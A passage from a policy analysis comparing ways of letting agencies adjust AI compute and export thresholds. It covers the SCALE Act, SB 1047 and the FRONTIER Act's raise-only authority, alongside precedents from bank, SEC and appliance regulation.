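Congress can avoid renewals if it writes a formula for the bound instead of a number. The most developed example in AI policy concerns chips. In an August 2025 letter to the Secretary of Commerce, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for exports to China. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make at a commercially relevant scale. He also proposed holding China's total computing power to 10% of the United States'.

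In April 2026, Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. Each year the Secretary of Commerce would set an upper limit on the performance of the AI chips that companies may export to China and several other countries. Raising the limit would loosen the rule, as raising a compute threshold does, because fewer chips would be banned. Capture by chipmakers would therefore push the limit up.

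Under the formula, the limit may not exceed 110% of the performance of the best qualifying chip from those countries. A chip qualifies only if its makers produce it steadily and in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of those countries' yearly demand for AI hardware. The bill also replaces the letter's 10% cap on total computing power with a tighter one, under which a licence application would normally be refused if approval would take the countries' combined AI hardware above 5% of the American total.

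Suppose the best qualifying Chinese chip scores 1,000 on the Secretary's performance measure. The limit can be at most 1,100. If Chinese factories mass-produce a chip that scores 1,500 the next year, the maximum rises to 1,650 without new legislation. A laboratory prototype scoring 3,000 doesn't raise the maximum, because it doesn't meet the production test. If no chip meets the test, the Secretary must follow a policy of denying all export applications.

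The SCALE Act also has a moving lower bound. The Secretary can't set the limit below the previous period's unless Congress receives a written determination that a specific national security threat requires it. So in the second year of the example, the Secretary could choose any limit from 1,100 to 1,650.

These two bounds can conflict. Suppose the Secretary sets the limit at 1,650, and factory problems then cut production of the newer Chinese chip to 20% of demand. Only the older chip now qualifies, so the maximum falls back to 1,100, but the bill also forbids a limit lower than last year's 1,650 without a security finding. The bill doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. Any bill that sets both a ceiling and a floor by formula should include a sentence specifying which one applies when they conflict.

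The best part of Moolenaar's proposal is that it ties the limit to what Chinese factories produce. In the letter, Moolenaar objects to tying it to American chips, for example by selling China the fourth-best model, because the limit would then rise whenever Nvidia or another American chipmaker improved its products.

An AI law could easily let a single company raise the ceiling too far. Suppose the law caps the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the ceiling is 10^26. But if one company then trains a model with 10^28, the ceiling rises to 10^27 and the agency can exempt nearly all of that company's rivals. Basing the ceiling on the fifth-largest run would help, because no single developer could then move it very far. The SCALE Act ignores prototypes for the same reason.

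For a capability law, the natural reference is the least compute anyone has used to match a named model on a fixed set of tests. Suppose the named model took 10^26 operations and a developer has now matched it with 4 × 10^24. If the statute lets the agency set the threshold anywhere from a third of the reference to three times the reference, the floor is 1.3 × 10^24 and the ceiling is 1.2 × 10^25. The ceiling stays at 9 times the floor in every later year, while a fixed band would need a ceiling 216 times its floor to last for three years.

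The reference is hard to measure for the same reasons the drift is hard to estimate. An agency that picks the tests can also move the band by picking different ones. The SCALE Act deals with this by freezing the Secretary's performance measures until two years after the first assessment and requiring notice to Congress before later changes.

Formulas work best with figures that somebody already counts. The reserve statute, for example, applies a lower reserve ratio to a bank's deposits below a certain line. The line began at $25 million, and every year the Fed must move it by 80% of the percentage change in total checking deposits. If deposits grow by 10%, a $25 million line becomes $27 million. The Fed has no say in the result, but it can apply the formula only because banks report their deposits. A bound tied to training compute would need similar reports from developers.

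Congress has shown little interest in the SCALE Act. By June 2026 it had no co-sponsors and had not moved since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders agreed in December to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, which is cruder than a rolling formula but much easier to explain.

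### California's $100 million test

SB 1047, listed in AGORA as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set no minimum or maximum number of operations for the yearly threshold updates by California's Government Operations Agency. But its $100 million training-cost test, which the agency could not change, worked as a floor in dollars. The bill measured training costs at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, and adjusted the $100 million each year for inflation.

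The test would have protected small developers well without requiring a forecast of how algorithms would improve. Its weakness was that developers would have estimated the cost themselves, though the bill required them to do so reasonably.

For a law about capability, however, this floor rises when it should fall. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Computing power per dollar has been growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so after three years the same sum would buy 4.8 × 10^26, ignoring inflation. By then, the threshold that matches the original capability would have fallen to 4.6 × 10^23, about a thousandth of that amount. At realistic prices, $100 million would buy fewer operations, but the gap would still widen ninefold every year.

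SB 1047 was meant to target capability, directing the agency to cover models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. But if it had become law, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would probably have cost too little to be covered, and the agency could not have corrected the problem even if it had recognised it.

The bill set no numerical ceiling. The agency could have raised the threshold to 10^28 as long as the rule still covered risky models and a new Board of Frontier Models approved it. The board was to have nine members, five chosen by the governor and four by the two houses of the legislature. One had to come from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, but none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until the agency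 issued its first rule.

After the veto, California's legislators became less willing to delegate authority. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's definitions by regulation. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

### Discretion over mid-sized banks

Bank regulation offers the best evidence of how an agency behaves inside a band, because one of the institutions the agency could have regulated more strictly collapsed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set tougher rules for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These are the parent companies that own banks, and this section calls them "banks" for simplicity.

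The Fed could raise the $50 billion threshold for only some of the rules, and only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators, recommended it. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017) lists the rules on contingent capital (debt that converts into shares in a crisis), plans for winding up a failed bank, limits on exposure to any one company, public disclosure and short-term debt. The Fed couldn't raise the threshold for the basic requirements on capital, liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly) and risk management, or for stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. So Congress set a floor of $50 billion and no ceiling for some rules, and fixed the threshold for the rest. The Fed could still make the rules with a fixed threshold lighter or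 heavier for different banks.

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for tougher bank standards to $250 billion. It also let the Fed apply any of those standards to a bank with $100 billion or more if the Fed finds this appropriate to protect financial stability or keep the bank sound. The Fed must consider the bank's riskiness, complexity, size and similar factors. This power is still in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted 11 domestic banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Another five, between $50 billion and $100 billion, automatically became exempt from the tougher standards.

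Congress limited the Fed's freedom over those 11 banks. The 2018 act still required periodic stress tests for them. It also changed one word in the rules for the whole regime, so that the Fed was required, rather than merely allowed, to adapt its standards to different kinds of bank. This was a fairly clear sign of the direction Congress wanted the Fed to take.

The Fed completed its rules in October 2019, sorting large banks into four categories. It put most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets in the least strict category, which required stress tests every two years instead of every year. Silicon Valley Bank grew into that category, had a little over $200 billion in assets by the end of 2022, and failed in March 2023.

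In April, the Federal Reserve (2023), which had been the bank's primary federal supervisor, published a review of its own role. Its *Executive Summary* gives four findings. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors didn't fully see how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them fast enough. The Fed's response to the 2018 act, together with a shift in supervisory policy, "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards, increasing complexity" and making supervisors less assertive.

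The Fed therefore had the legal power to apply tougher standards to Silicon Valley Bank but had chosen lighter ones. The $100 billion floor was low enough to cover the bank, and the Fed needed only to find that a standard would keep one bank sound. A floor allows an agency to act but doesn't require it to, so an AI agency with a threshold of 10^26 and a floor of 10^25 could also choose lighter standards for every model in between.

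A drafter might respond by starting at the strict end, which here would mean setting the line at $100 billion and letting the Fed exempt larger banks if it gave written reasons. If the Fed then did nothing, the tougher rules would stay in place. This probably would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed wrote its lighter rules deliberately, after Congress had encouraged it to, and would probably have written the exemptions as well.

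The case also shows that an agency can have a lot left to decide even when the top of a band is a small multiple of the bottom. The top of the bank band was only 2.5 times the bottom, yet 11 banks fell within it. The top of a compute band from 10^25 to 10^26 is only ten times the bottom, but the band contains most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25 by mid-2025. Before choosing the two ends, a drafter should list the models between them and consider whether exempting them all, or covering them all, would be tolerable.

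How much the lighter rules contributed to the failure is disputed. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the think tank American Action Forum, describes the review as blaming the 2018 reform. But three of the review's four findings concern the bank's managers and its supervisors, and the fourth criticises the Fed's own approach as well as its response to the statute. The Fed was also judging itself, and had some reason to share the blame with Congress. The case doesn't clearly show capture either, because an agency that loosens its rules after Congress passes a law to relieve banks may just be following instructions. If the main failure was that supervisors found problems and didn't insist on fixes, a different asset threshold would have made little difference.

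## Authority only to raise the threshold

Raise-only authority has a floor at the starting number and no ceiling. The main current example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the U.S. House on July 23. The bill starts with California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it below 10^26.

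The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two members had released about seven weeks earlier. The draft already matched California's definition of a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), so the starting threshold stayed the same.

Much of the rest changed between the draft and the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's limits on state law. The FRONTIER Act displaces state law only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It also has a top tier of "very large" developers, which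 is missing from the key definitions listed in *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, a guide to the draft from Trahan's office.

The draft gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Commerce Department, a part in overseeing outside verifiers. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The FRONTIER Act gives that role to the new Under Secretary and authorises no money for the office beyond fees that pay for a register of developers. The Under Secretary may therefore have few staff to study whether to raise the threshold.

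LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House also referred it to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the bill's cosponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, the session where a committee debates and amends a bill.

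### Section 3(f), step by step

Section 3(f) of the introduced bill lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the dollar amounts that sort frontier developers into tiers. The dollar amounts apply to a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
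| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

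Raising a dollar amount moves some companies to a lighter tier, but raising the compute threshold can exempt a company from the act entirely, because a developer with no model above the threshold isn't in any tier.

The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to leave out those whose activities don't. The factors to consider are advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of developing and training models, inflation, and the effect on regulated companies.

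At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, determine whether an increase is warranted, and publish the determination and its basis on a Commerce Department website. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to make a finding on whether a threshold is too high, or to send the determination to Congress. By contrast, it requires a yearly review of the rules on safety frameworks.

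An increase must go through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. It takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and applies only to obligations that arise from then on. If an Under Secretary waited two years for the first review and spent another year on the rule, the increase would take effect about three and a half years after enactment, though the Under Secretary could start earlier.

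The 180-day delay is odd for a power that can only relieve companies of duties, because such delays usually give people time to prepare for new obligations. Here it would mainly help critics, who could go to court or to Congress while the models were still covered.

The clause also has some easily fixed drafting errors. It cites lettered subsections of section 2, which has only numbered paragraphs. It also directs the Under Secretary to consider companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", although the transparency duties are in section 4.

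### Criteria that can call for a lower number

The mismatch between the criteria and the power is harder to fix. Gains in algorithmic efficiency may justify lowering the threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it. If 10^26 operations is the right threshold when the bill becomes law, and the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold each year, the right threshold after two years is 2.8 × 10^24. An Under Secretary who accepted that estimate would have to leave the threshold unchanged and publish a finding that no increase was warranted.

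The problem may already exist, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. King supports the bill but objects to this part of it, because the most advanced developer might reach the same capabilities with less computation than before, or with less than its competitors use, and it isn't safe to assume progress will always come from bigger training runs. King argues that the Under Secretary should at least be able to move the compute threshold in either direction.

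A defender of the clause could reply that the criteria never call for a lower threshold. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a frontier developer's work on a *frontier model* will contribute to harm on the same scale as in SB 53's definition. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore presents no catastrophic risk, even if it can help someone build a biological weapon.

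That reading removes the contradiction but makes the criteria nearly useless. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would by definition no longer present catastrophic risk, so raising the threshold would itself supply the justification for raising it. A court would probably look for a more sensible interpretation, but the drafters shouldn't rely on that. They could define catastrophic risk by reference to a "foundation model", which the bill already defines without a compute threshold, and drop the requirement that the developer be a frontier developer.

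It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next wants to lower it to 3 × 10^26. The new number is still an increase over the 10^26 in the statute, and agencies can normally amend or repeal their own rules, so the change might be lawful. But the bill grants a power to "increase", and the review covers only whether an increase is warranted, so a court could conclude that each change must raise the threshold further.

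Reversibility matters a great deal if the industry captures the agency. When the agency can't reverse its own increases, one Under Secretary friendly to the industry can exempt most of it until Congress passes a new law. If increases are reversible, a later administration can repair a bad one, though making the rule takes time. A drafter who wants raise-only authority should add a sentence allowing the agency to reverse its own increases, down to the number in the statute.

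### Emergency orders and state law

The same compute threshold determines when the government can stop a dangerous model. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order by making a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, each day counts as a separate violation, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

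An Under Secretary who raised the threshold to reduce developers' paperwork would therefore also remove the exempted models from the Secretary's emergency powers. As a partial exception, an order against a frontier model normally extends to modified versions of it and to models that a developer later trains in substantial part on its outputs, so it could cover a distilled model far below the threshold. But the original order must still be against a frontier model.

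Section 8 is also the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity also covers only frontier models, so if the threshold rose, other agencies could use whatever powers they have over the models it exempted. It would be simpler to let the threshold for transparency reports rise while keeping emergency powers over every foundation model, because an emergency power burdens a developer very little unless its model is dangerous.

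The effect on state law is harder to predict. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at closely related state statutes and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Suppose the federal threshold rises to 10^27 and a company then releases a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. The federal duties would not cover the model, but SB 53, as written, still would. Whether California could enforce SB 53 would depend on how a court reads section 9 of the federal bill.

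For transparency and audits, section 9 displaces state rules about "catastrophic risks". If that term covers only models above the federal threshold, California regains its authority over this model when the threshold rises. But section 9 refers throughout to "an AI model" rather than a frontier model, which suggests that Congress meant to keep states out of the subject entirely. That reading is stronger for incident reporting, because section 9 covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model and doesn't rely on the term "catastrophic risks".

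On the broader reading, raising the threshold could leave a model with no state or federal duties on these subjects. Redefining catastrophic risk to cover all foundation models, as suggested above, would make the broader reading more likely. A drafter who makes that change should also limit section 9 to models that the federal duties cover.

### The case for raise-only authority

There is still a serious case for raise-only authority. Lowering the threshold brings in companies that were outside the law when Congress voted on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, those companies would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for reporting failures, and could be ordered to stop using their own model. Many people would want elected legislators to decide whether to impose these legal duties on more companies. Raising the threshold only gives up authority that Congress has already granted,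 so there is less reason to require another vote.

Authority only to raise the threshold also lets smaller developers plan. A company preparing a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would know, and could tell its investors, that a new administration could not bring the model under the act. If the agency could move the threshold both ways, every developer somewhat below it would have to keep track of the agency's plans. Raise-only authority completely prevents an agency from lowering the threshold to supervise university laboratories, and no one has to forecast the right floor.

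The growth in training runs is another argument for this authority. The Center for Data Innovation concludes from Epoch AI's forecast that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will eventually cover a couple of hundred. It calls this a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsors also have a small group in mind. Obernolte said the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and cosponsor Scott Franklin spoke of a "handful of companies". An Under Secretary with a small staff might oversee ten models better than 200.

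Finally, Congress may be quicker to extend a law than to relax one. A serious incident puts pressure on legislators to cover more models, while few voters will complain that a mid-sized developer has to file an unnecessary report. On this view, the agency should be able to raise the threshold because Congress is likely to neglect doing so. Kelley reports that after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, which offers some support for this argument.

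### How well the case holds up

The argument from growth suits a law about the biggest developers, but the FRONTIER Act's criteria concern catastrophic risk. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations three years from now will be as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10^28 today, which is probably far more than any developer has used. Such a model might be ordinary for its time and still be more dangerous than anything that exists now. Better defences could justify exempting it, but the existence of many similar models would not.

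The Center for Data Innovation warns that efficient training and distillation will let risky models escape the law, and that models with identical capabilities may end up under different rules. It wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. It doesn't argue for a threshold that can only rise. Its proposal would give the agency much more discretion than section 3(f) does, which the Center, though a critic of over-regulation, would accept to get a more accurate definition.

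There is less reason to worry about small developers under this bill than under many others, because the dollar tests already protect them. If the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold to 10^25, a newly covered start-up would have to publish reports on its frontier models and report critical incidents, and it could receive an emergency order. But it would not need a safety framework, an audit or a licensed verifier until it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million.

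A drafter can address the real concern about planning without forbidding reductions. The law could apply a lower threshold only to models whose training begins after the new number takes effect. The bill's 180-day delay would be far more useful for reductions than for increases, because it would give a company time to finish a run already under way or change its plans. Congress can answer the objection about elected legislators by voting for a floor of, say, 10^25 in the original statute. Every company above the floor would then be within a range Congress had chosen.

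Relying on Congress to expand coverage when needed means waiting for an incident and then for a bill. The Hugging Face case also suggests that legislators may respond to an incident by adding duties without checking whom those duties cover. If Subramanyam had in mind the incident that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the 10^26 threshold missed, new containment duties for models above that threshold might not have applied to it.

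The bigger danger is capture, because section 3(f) would let a captured agency raise the threshold as high as it wants. The Under Secretary would have to justify the increase under the criteria and answer public comments, but the criteria are a weak restraint because the definition of catastrophic risk is circular. The Secretary of Commerce would also choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so Congress would have little influence over who held this power.

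An honest agency could also do damage. It might raise the threshold because of the number of covered models, then find a year later that algorithms had improved faster than it expected. Even if a court let it reverse the increase, it could not lower the threshold below 10^26.

King suggests that the law should also cover a model below the compute threshold if it scores high enough on any one of a set of demanding benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. This would catch efficient and distilled models. But it would also let the department extend the law by choosing easier benchmarks, so anyone who favours raise-only authority as a guard against overreach should object to it as strongly as to a power to lower the threshold. Developers would also lose some of the certainty that a compute threshold gives them, because they can't know a model's scores before they train it.

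Starting with a lower threshold is a simpler way to reduce the harm. If the statute began at 10^25 operations, the agency could raise the threshold for models that turned out not to need oversight, and Congress wouldn't have to trust it with any power to extend the law. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the right threshold would be below the floor again after only about 15 months. The lower threshold would also cover more companies from the first day, which is David Sacks's objection to 10^25.

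Raise-only authority makes more sense for the dollar amounts. Inflation reduces the real value of $50 million every year, so a fixed amount slowly brings in smaller companies, and the agency can correct for this by raising it. But raising the amounts can't fix every mistake. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue and still escape the top tier, because the bill requires a developer to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. It would escape the middle tier too. The Under Secretary couldn't fix this by lowering the revenue amounts, so King wants Congress to make either test sufficient.

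### Investment advisers and "such higher amount"

US securities law has had a raise-only threshold since 1996, when Congress amended the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to divide the supervision of investment advisers between the states and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms managing less than $25 million generally had to register with their state. The SEC could raise that threshold to "such higher amount" as it thought appropriate for the purposes of the act, but could not lower it.

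The SEC soon used this power, but cautiously. In 1997 it raised the threshold for mandatory federal registration by 20%, from $25 million to $30 million, and let firms between those amounts choose whether to register federally. It then left the threshold unchanged for the next 13 years. Consumer prices rose by nearly 40% between 1996 and 2010, so keeping up with inflation would have required raising the original $25 million to about $35 million.

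Congress made the large change itself in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which moved most firms with between $25 million and $100 million to state supervision so that the SEC could concentrate on larger ones, including many hedge fund advisers that had not had to register before. More than 2,000 firms switched. Congress again let the SEC set the threshold above $100 million, and in 2011 the SEC again made a small adjustment. It required firms to register once they reached $110 million and let those already registered stay until they fell below $90 million, so that ordinary market movements wouldn't move firms back and forth between regulators.

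The SEC's record is some evidence against the fear that an agency with raise-only authority will rush to exempt the firms it regulates. The SEC did too little with its authority, and Congress had to quadruple the threshold to catch up. But this is only one case, and the SEC faced different pressure, since some advisers preferred a single federal regulator to several state ones. The right threshold for advisers also rose slowly, so the SEC was allowed to follow it, whereas the right compute threshold in a law about capability falls, and much faster.

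The SEC could also admit firms below the threshold when keeping them out would be unfair or inconsistent with the act's purposes. It did this for advisers that would otherwise have had to register in many states, and for some that worked only through the internet. An AI statute could similarly let the agency cover an individual model below the threshold if the agency found in writing that the model was dangerous, while forbidding it to lower the threshold for everyone.

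The most useful part of the precedent is how it treats firms below the threshold. An adviser that left the SEC's supervision normally came under a state's, and in the 2010 changes Congress kept mid-sized firms with the SEC if their home state wouldn't examine them. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision. Its drafters could follow the precedent by adding a sentence that allows states to regulate any AI model exempted by an increase in the federal threshold.

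## Authority only to lower the threshold

Lower-only authority is the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's approach and makes the number in the statute a ceiling. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, the agency can lower the threshold to match, so Congress doesn't have to predict how fast that requirement will fall.

As with raise-only authority, the drafter has to decide whether the agency can reverse its own changes. The agency can later raise a threshold it has lowered if the only requirement is that the new threshold be below the number in the statute. If each new threshold must instead be below the one in force, the agency can never go back, and the limit is a ratchet. US securities law has a limit tied to the statutory number and the law on appliance efficiency has a ratchet, and agencies have tried to avoid both.

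### The case for lower-only authority

An agency captured by the AI industry would want to raise the threshold, but a clause that only permits lowering it rules this out. The agency could help the industry only by leaving the threshold unchanged, which does harm when the threshold should be falling. Full delegation would be worse, because the same agency could raise the threshold immediately.

Lower-only authority lets the agency act for the public when a threshold is too high, and leaves companies to ask Congress for relief when it is too low. This division makes sense because companies that are wrongly covered know it, and many can afford lobbyists. Members of the public put at risk by a high threshold are unlikely to lobby, since they may never have heard of the model that endangers them.

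In a law about capability, a cut that goes too far also corrects itself. If the agency sets the threshold ten times too low, the right threshold falls to that level in about 15 months. But if an agency with raise-only authority raises the threshold too far, the error grows sixfold each year.

### The case against it

Lower-only authority works only if the right threshold keeps falling. In a law aimed at the developers with the largest training runs, the right threshold rises over time, and the agency can't raise the legal one to match. Epoch AI expects 200 or more notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. If most of them turn out to be ordinary products, the agency will still have to collect reports on all of them until Congress changes the number. The right threshold could also rise in a law aimed at dangerous capabilities, if better defences made once-dangerous models harmless.

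The more obvious danger is that the agency will lower the threshold too far. A statutory minimum limits how far it can go but, like the floor of any band, leaves the agency a lot of room in the early years if it is set low enough that it won't soon need changing.

Authority only to lower the threshold can also make a careful agency too slow. Suppose that a year after the threshold was set at 10^26, the agency is making its first cut, and its experts disagree about whether the yearly saving in compute is fourfold or twentyfold. The right threshold is then either 2.5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. An agency that could reverse itself might choose 10^25 and adjust later. A careful agency that could not would choose 2.5 × 10^25, to avoid a cut that it might regret and could not undo. If the saving is really twentyfold, that threshold will be five times too high, and an equally careful cut the next year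 will leave it 25 times too high. Companies would also fight each cut harder if they knew that no later administration could undo it.

This last problem is easy to fix by letting the agency reverse its own cuts. The growing burden is harder to fix, and the best evidence of how it develops comes from half a century of stock-market reporting.

### Form 13F and "such lesser amount"

In 1975 Congress added section 13(f) to the Securities Exchange Act. It requires investment managers who control at least $100 million of US-listed shares to report their holdings to the SEC, which they do every quarter on Form 13F. The SEC may set the threshold at "such lesser amount" as it chooses, but not below $10 million.

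The threshold worked well at first. A Senate committee expected it to cover about 300 managers, who held about 75% of all institutional shareholdings by value, according to the SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020). By 2018 the US stock market was worth nearly 36 times as much as in 1975, and 5,089 managers were filing reports, 17 times the original number. If the largest AI training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow nearly 36-fold in a little over two years.

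The SEC never used its power to lower the threshold, but inflation greatly reduced the threshold's real value. The SEC calculated that $100 million in 1975 was equivalent to $453 million in 2018, so by 2018 the $100 million threshold was worth about $22 million in 1975 money, not far above the legal minimum. In 2006 the SEC's staff studied raising the threshold to $300 million, and its inspector general later recommended updating that study, but the threshold stayed at $100 million.

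In July 2020 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion, to match the growth of the stock market. It also considered other yardsticks, which gave very different results:

| Yardstick | Equivalent of $100 million in 1975 | Rounded threshold | Filers released | Reported value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending prices (PCE) | $358 million | $400 million | 57% | 98.1% |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | $453 million | $500 million | 63% | 97.6% |
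| Size of the stock market | $3.57 billion | $3.5 billion | 89% | 90.8% |
| Total stock-market returns | $9.33 billion | $9.5 billion | about 94% | about 85% |

The proposal would have exempted 4,539 of the 5,089 filers from reporting. The SEC argued that Congress had wanted reports from the largest managers, and that the remaining filers would still account for most of the reported shares. It estimated that each exempted manager would save $15,000 to $30,000 a year in direct costs. Smaller managers would also no longer have to show rivals what they were buying.

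The statute let the SEC choose only a lesser amount. To get around this limit, the SEC pointed to section 13(f)(3), which lets it exempt "any manager or class of managers" from reporting. On this theory, it could treat all managers between $100 million and $3.5 billion as a class and exempt them. The SEC also quoted the Senate committee's 1975 report, which described it as having authority to "raise or lower" the threshold, and cited section 36 of the same act, a broader exemption power.

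SEC Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented, writing that this use of the exemption power would "vitiate the limit that Congress placed on our authority" and in effect reverse the statute's meaning. The law firm Schulte reports that Lee also called the estimated savings "greatly overstated" and objected to losing information about $2.3 trillion in assets.

The Senate report is weak support. The law professor Alexander Platt points out in *The SEC's Proposal To Raise The § 13(f) Reporting Threshold* that the committee was describing an earlier version of the bill, which let the SEC choose "such other amount". The House then changed "other" to "lesser", and a committee of both chambers kept the change. This history suggests that Congress considered a power to raise the threshold and decided against it.

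The SEC had a better argument in the exemption power itself, but it could grant an exemption only if it found the exemption consistent with protecting investors and with the purposes of section 13(f). Maxine Waters, who then chaired the House committee that oversees the SEC, argued in *Letter to the Hon. Jay Clayton* (2020) that an exemption at 35 times the statutory threshold could not meet that test, because Congress had shown its purpose by allowing only lower amounts. The SEC could answer that the purpose was to cover the largest managers and that $100 million no longer identified them. Waters's argument is probably stronger, since the SEC's reading gives the word "lesser" almost no effect.

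No court had to decide, because the proposal collapsed. Goldman Sachs analysts counted 2,238 comment letters against it and 24 in favour, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC reportedly shelving proposed change to stock reporting threshold*. Public companies wrote that they used the reports to find out who owned their shares. Even the two main hedge-fund lobby groups questioned the estimated savings. The Investment Adviser Association, whose members stood to benefit, thought the proposed $3.5 billion threshold was too high and suggested $500 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Critics pummel SEC effort to boost reporting threshold for money managers*. By October, SEC officials had heard that the plan was dead, although the agency still publicly called the $100 million threshold outdated. Platt said in Institutional Investor's *Why the SEC May Have Scrapped Its Controversial 13F Proposal*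 that the legal error might have been another reason to drop it.

The case shows that a general power to exempt can undo a one-way limit. An AI agency with the power to exempt "any class of developers" could exempt every developer whose largest model took less than 10^28 operations, without changing the statute's threshold of 10^26. The words "such lesser amount" gave the SEC's opponents a good argument, but the letters, many of them from people who used the reports in their work, probably did more to stop the proposal. Reports under a new AI law would have fewer such users, so the law's drafter shouldn't count on public comments to enforce the limit.

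Form 13F also supports the critics of lower-only authority. The SEC revised the form in 2022 without changing the threshold, which was still $100 million in an SEC (2025) notice. In 50 years, the managers who wanted relief have not obtained it from Congress. The delay has been tolerable because reporting costs a firm at most tens of thousands of dollars a year. It would be much less tolerable if firms above the threshold had to undergo yearly audits or get a permit.

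Raising a threshold is simpler where no such limit applies. In April 2026 the SEC and another federal agency proposed raising the threshold for Form PF, a report that private fund advisers file, from $150 million to $1 billion. Like the Form 13F plan, this would keep over 90% of the assets covered while nearly half of the filers would no longer have to file, according to Orrick (2026). The agencies had set the $150 million threshold themselves, so they did not need a legal argument about exemptions to raise it.

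### Appliance standards that can only get stricter

Under the one-way rule for appliance standards in 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product or reduces its minimum efficiency. Tightening an efficiency standard is like lowering a compute threshold because both make the law stricter.

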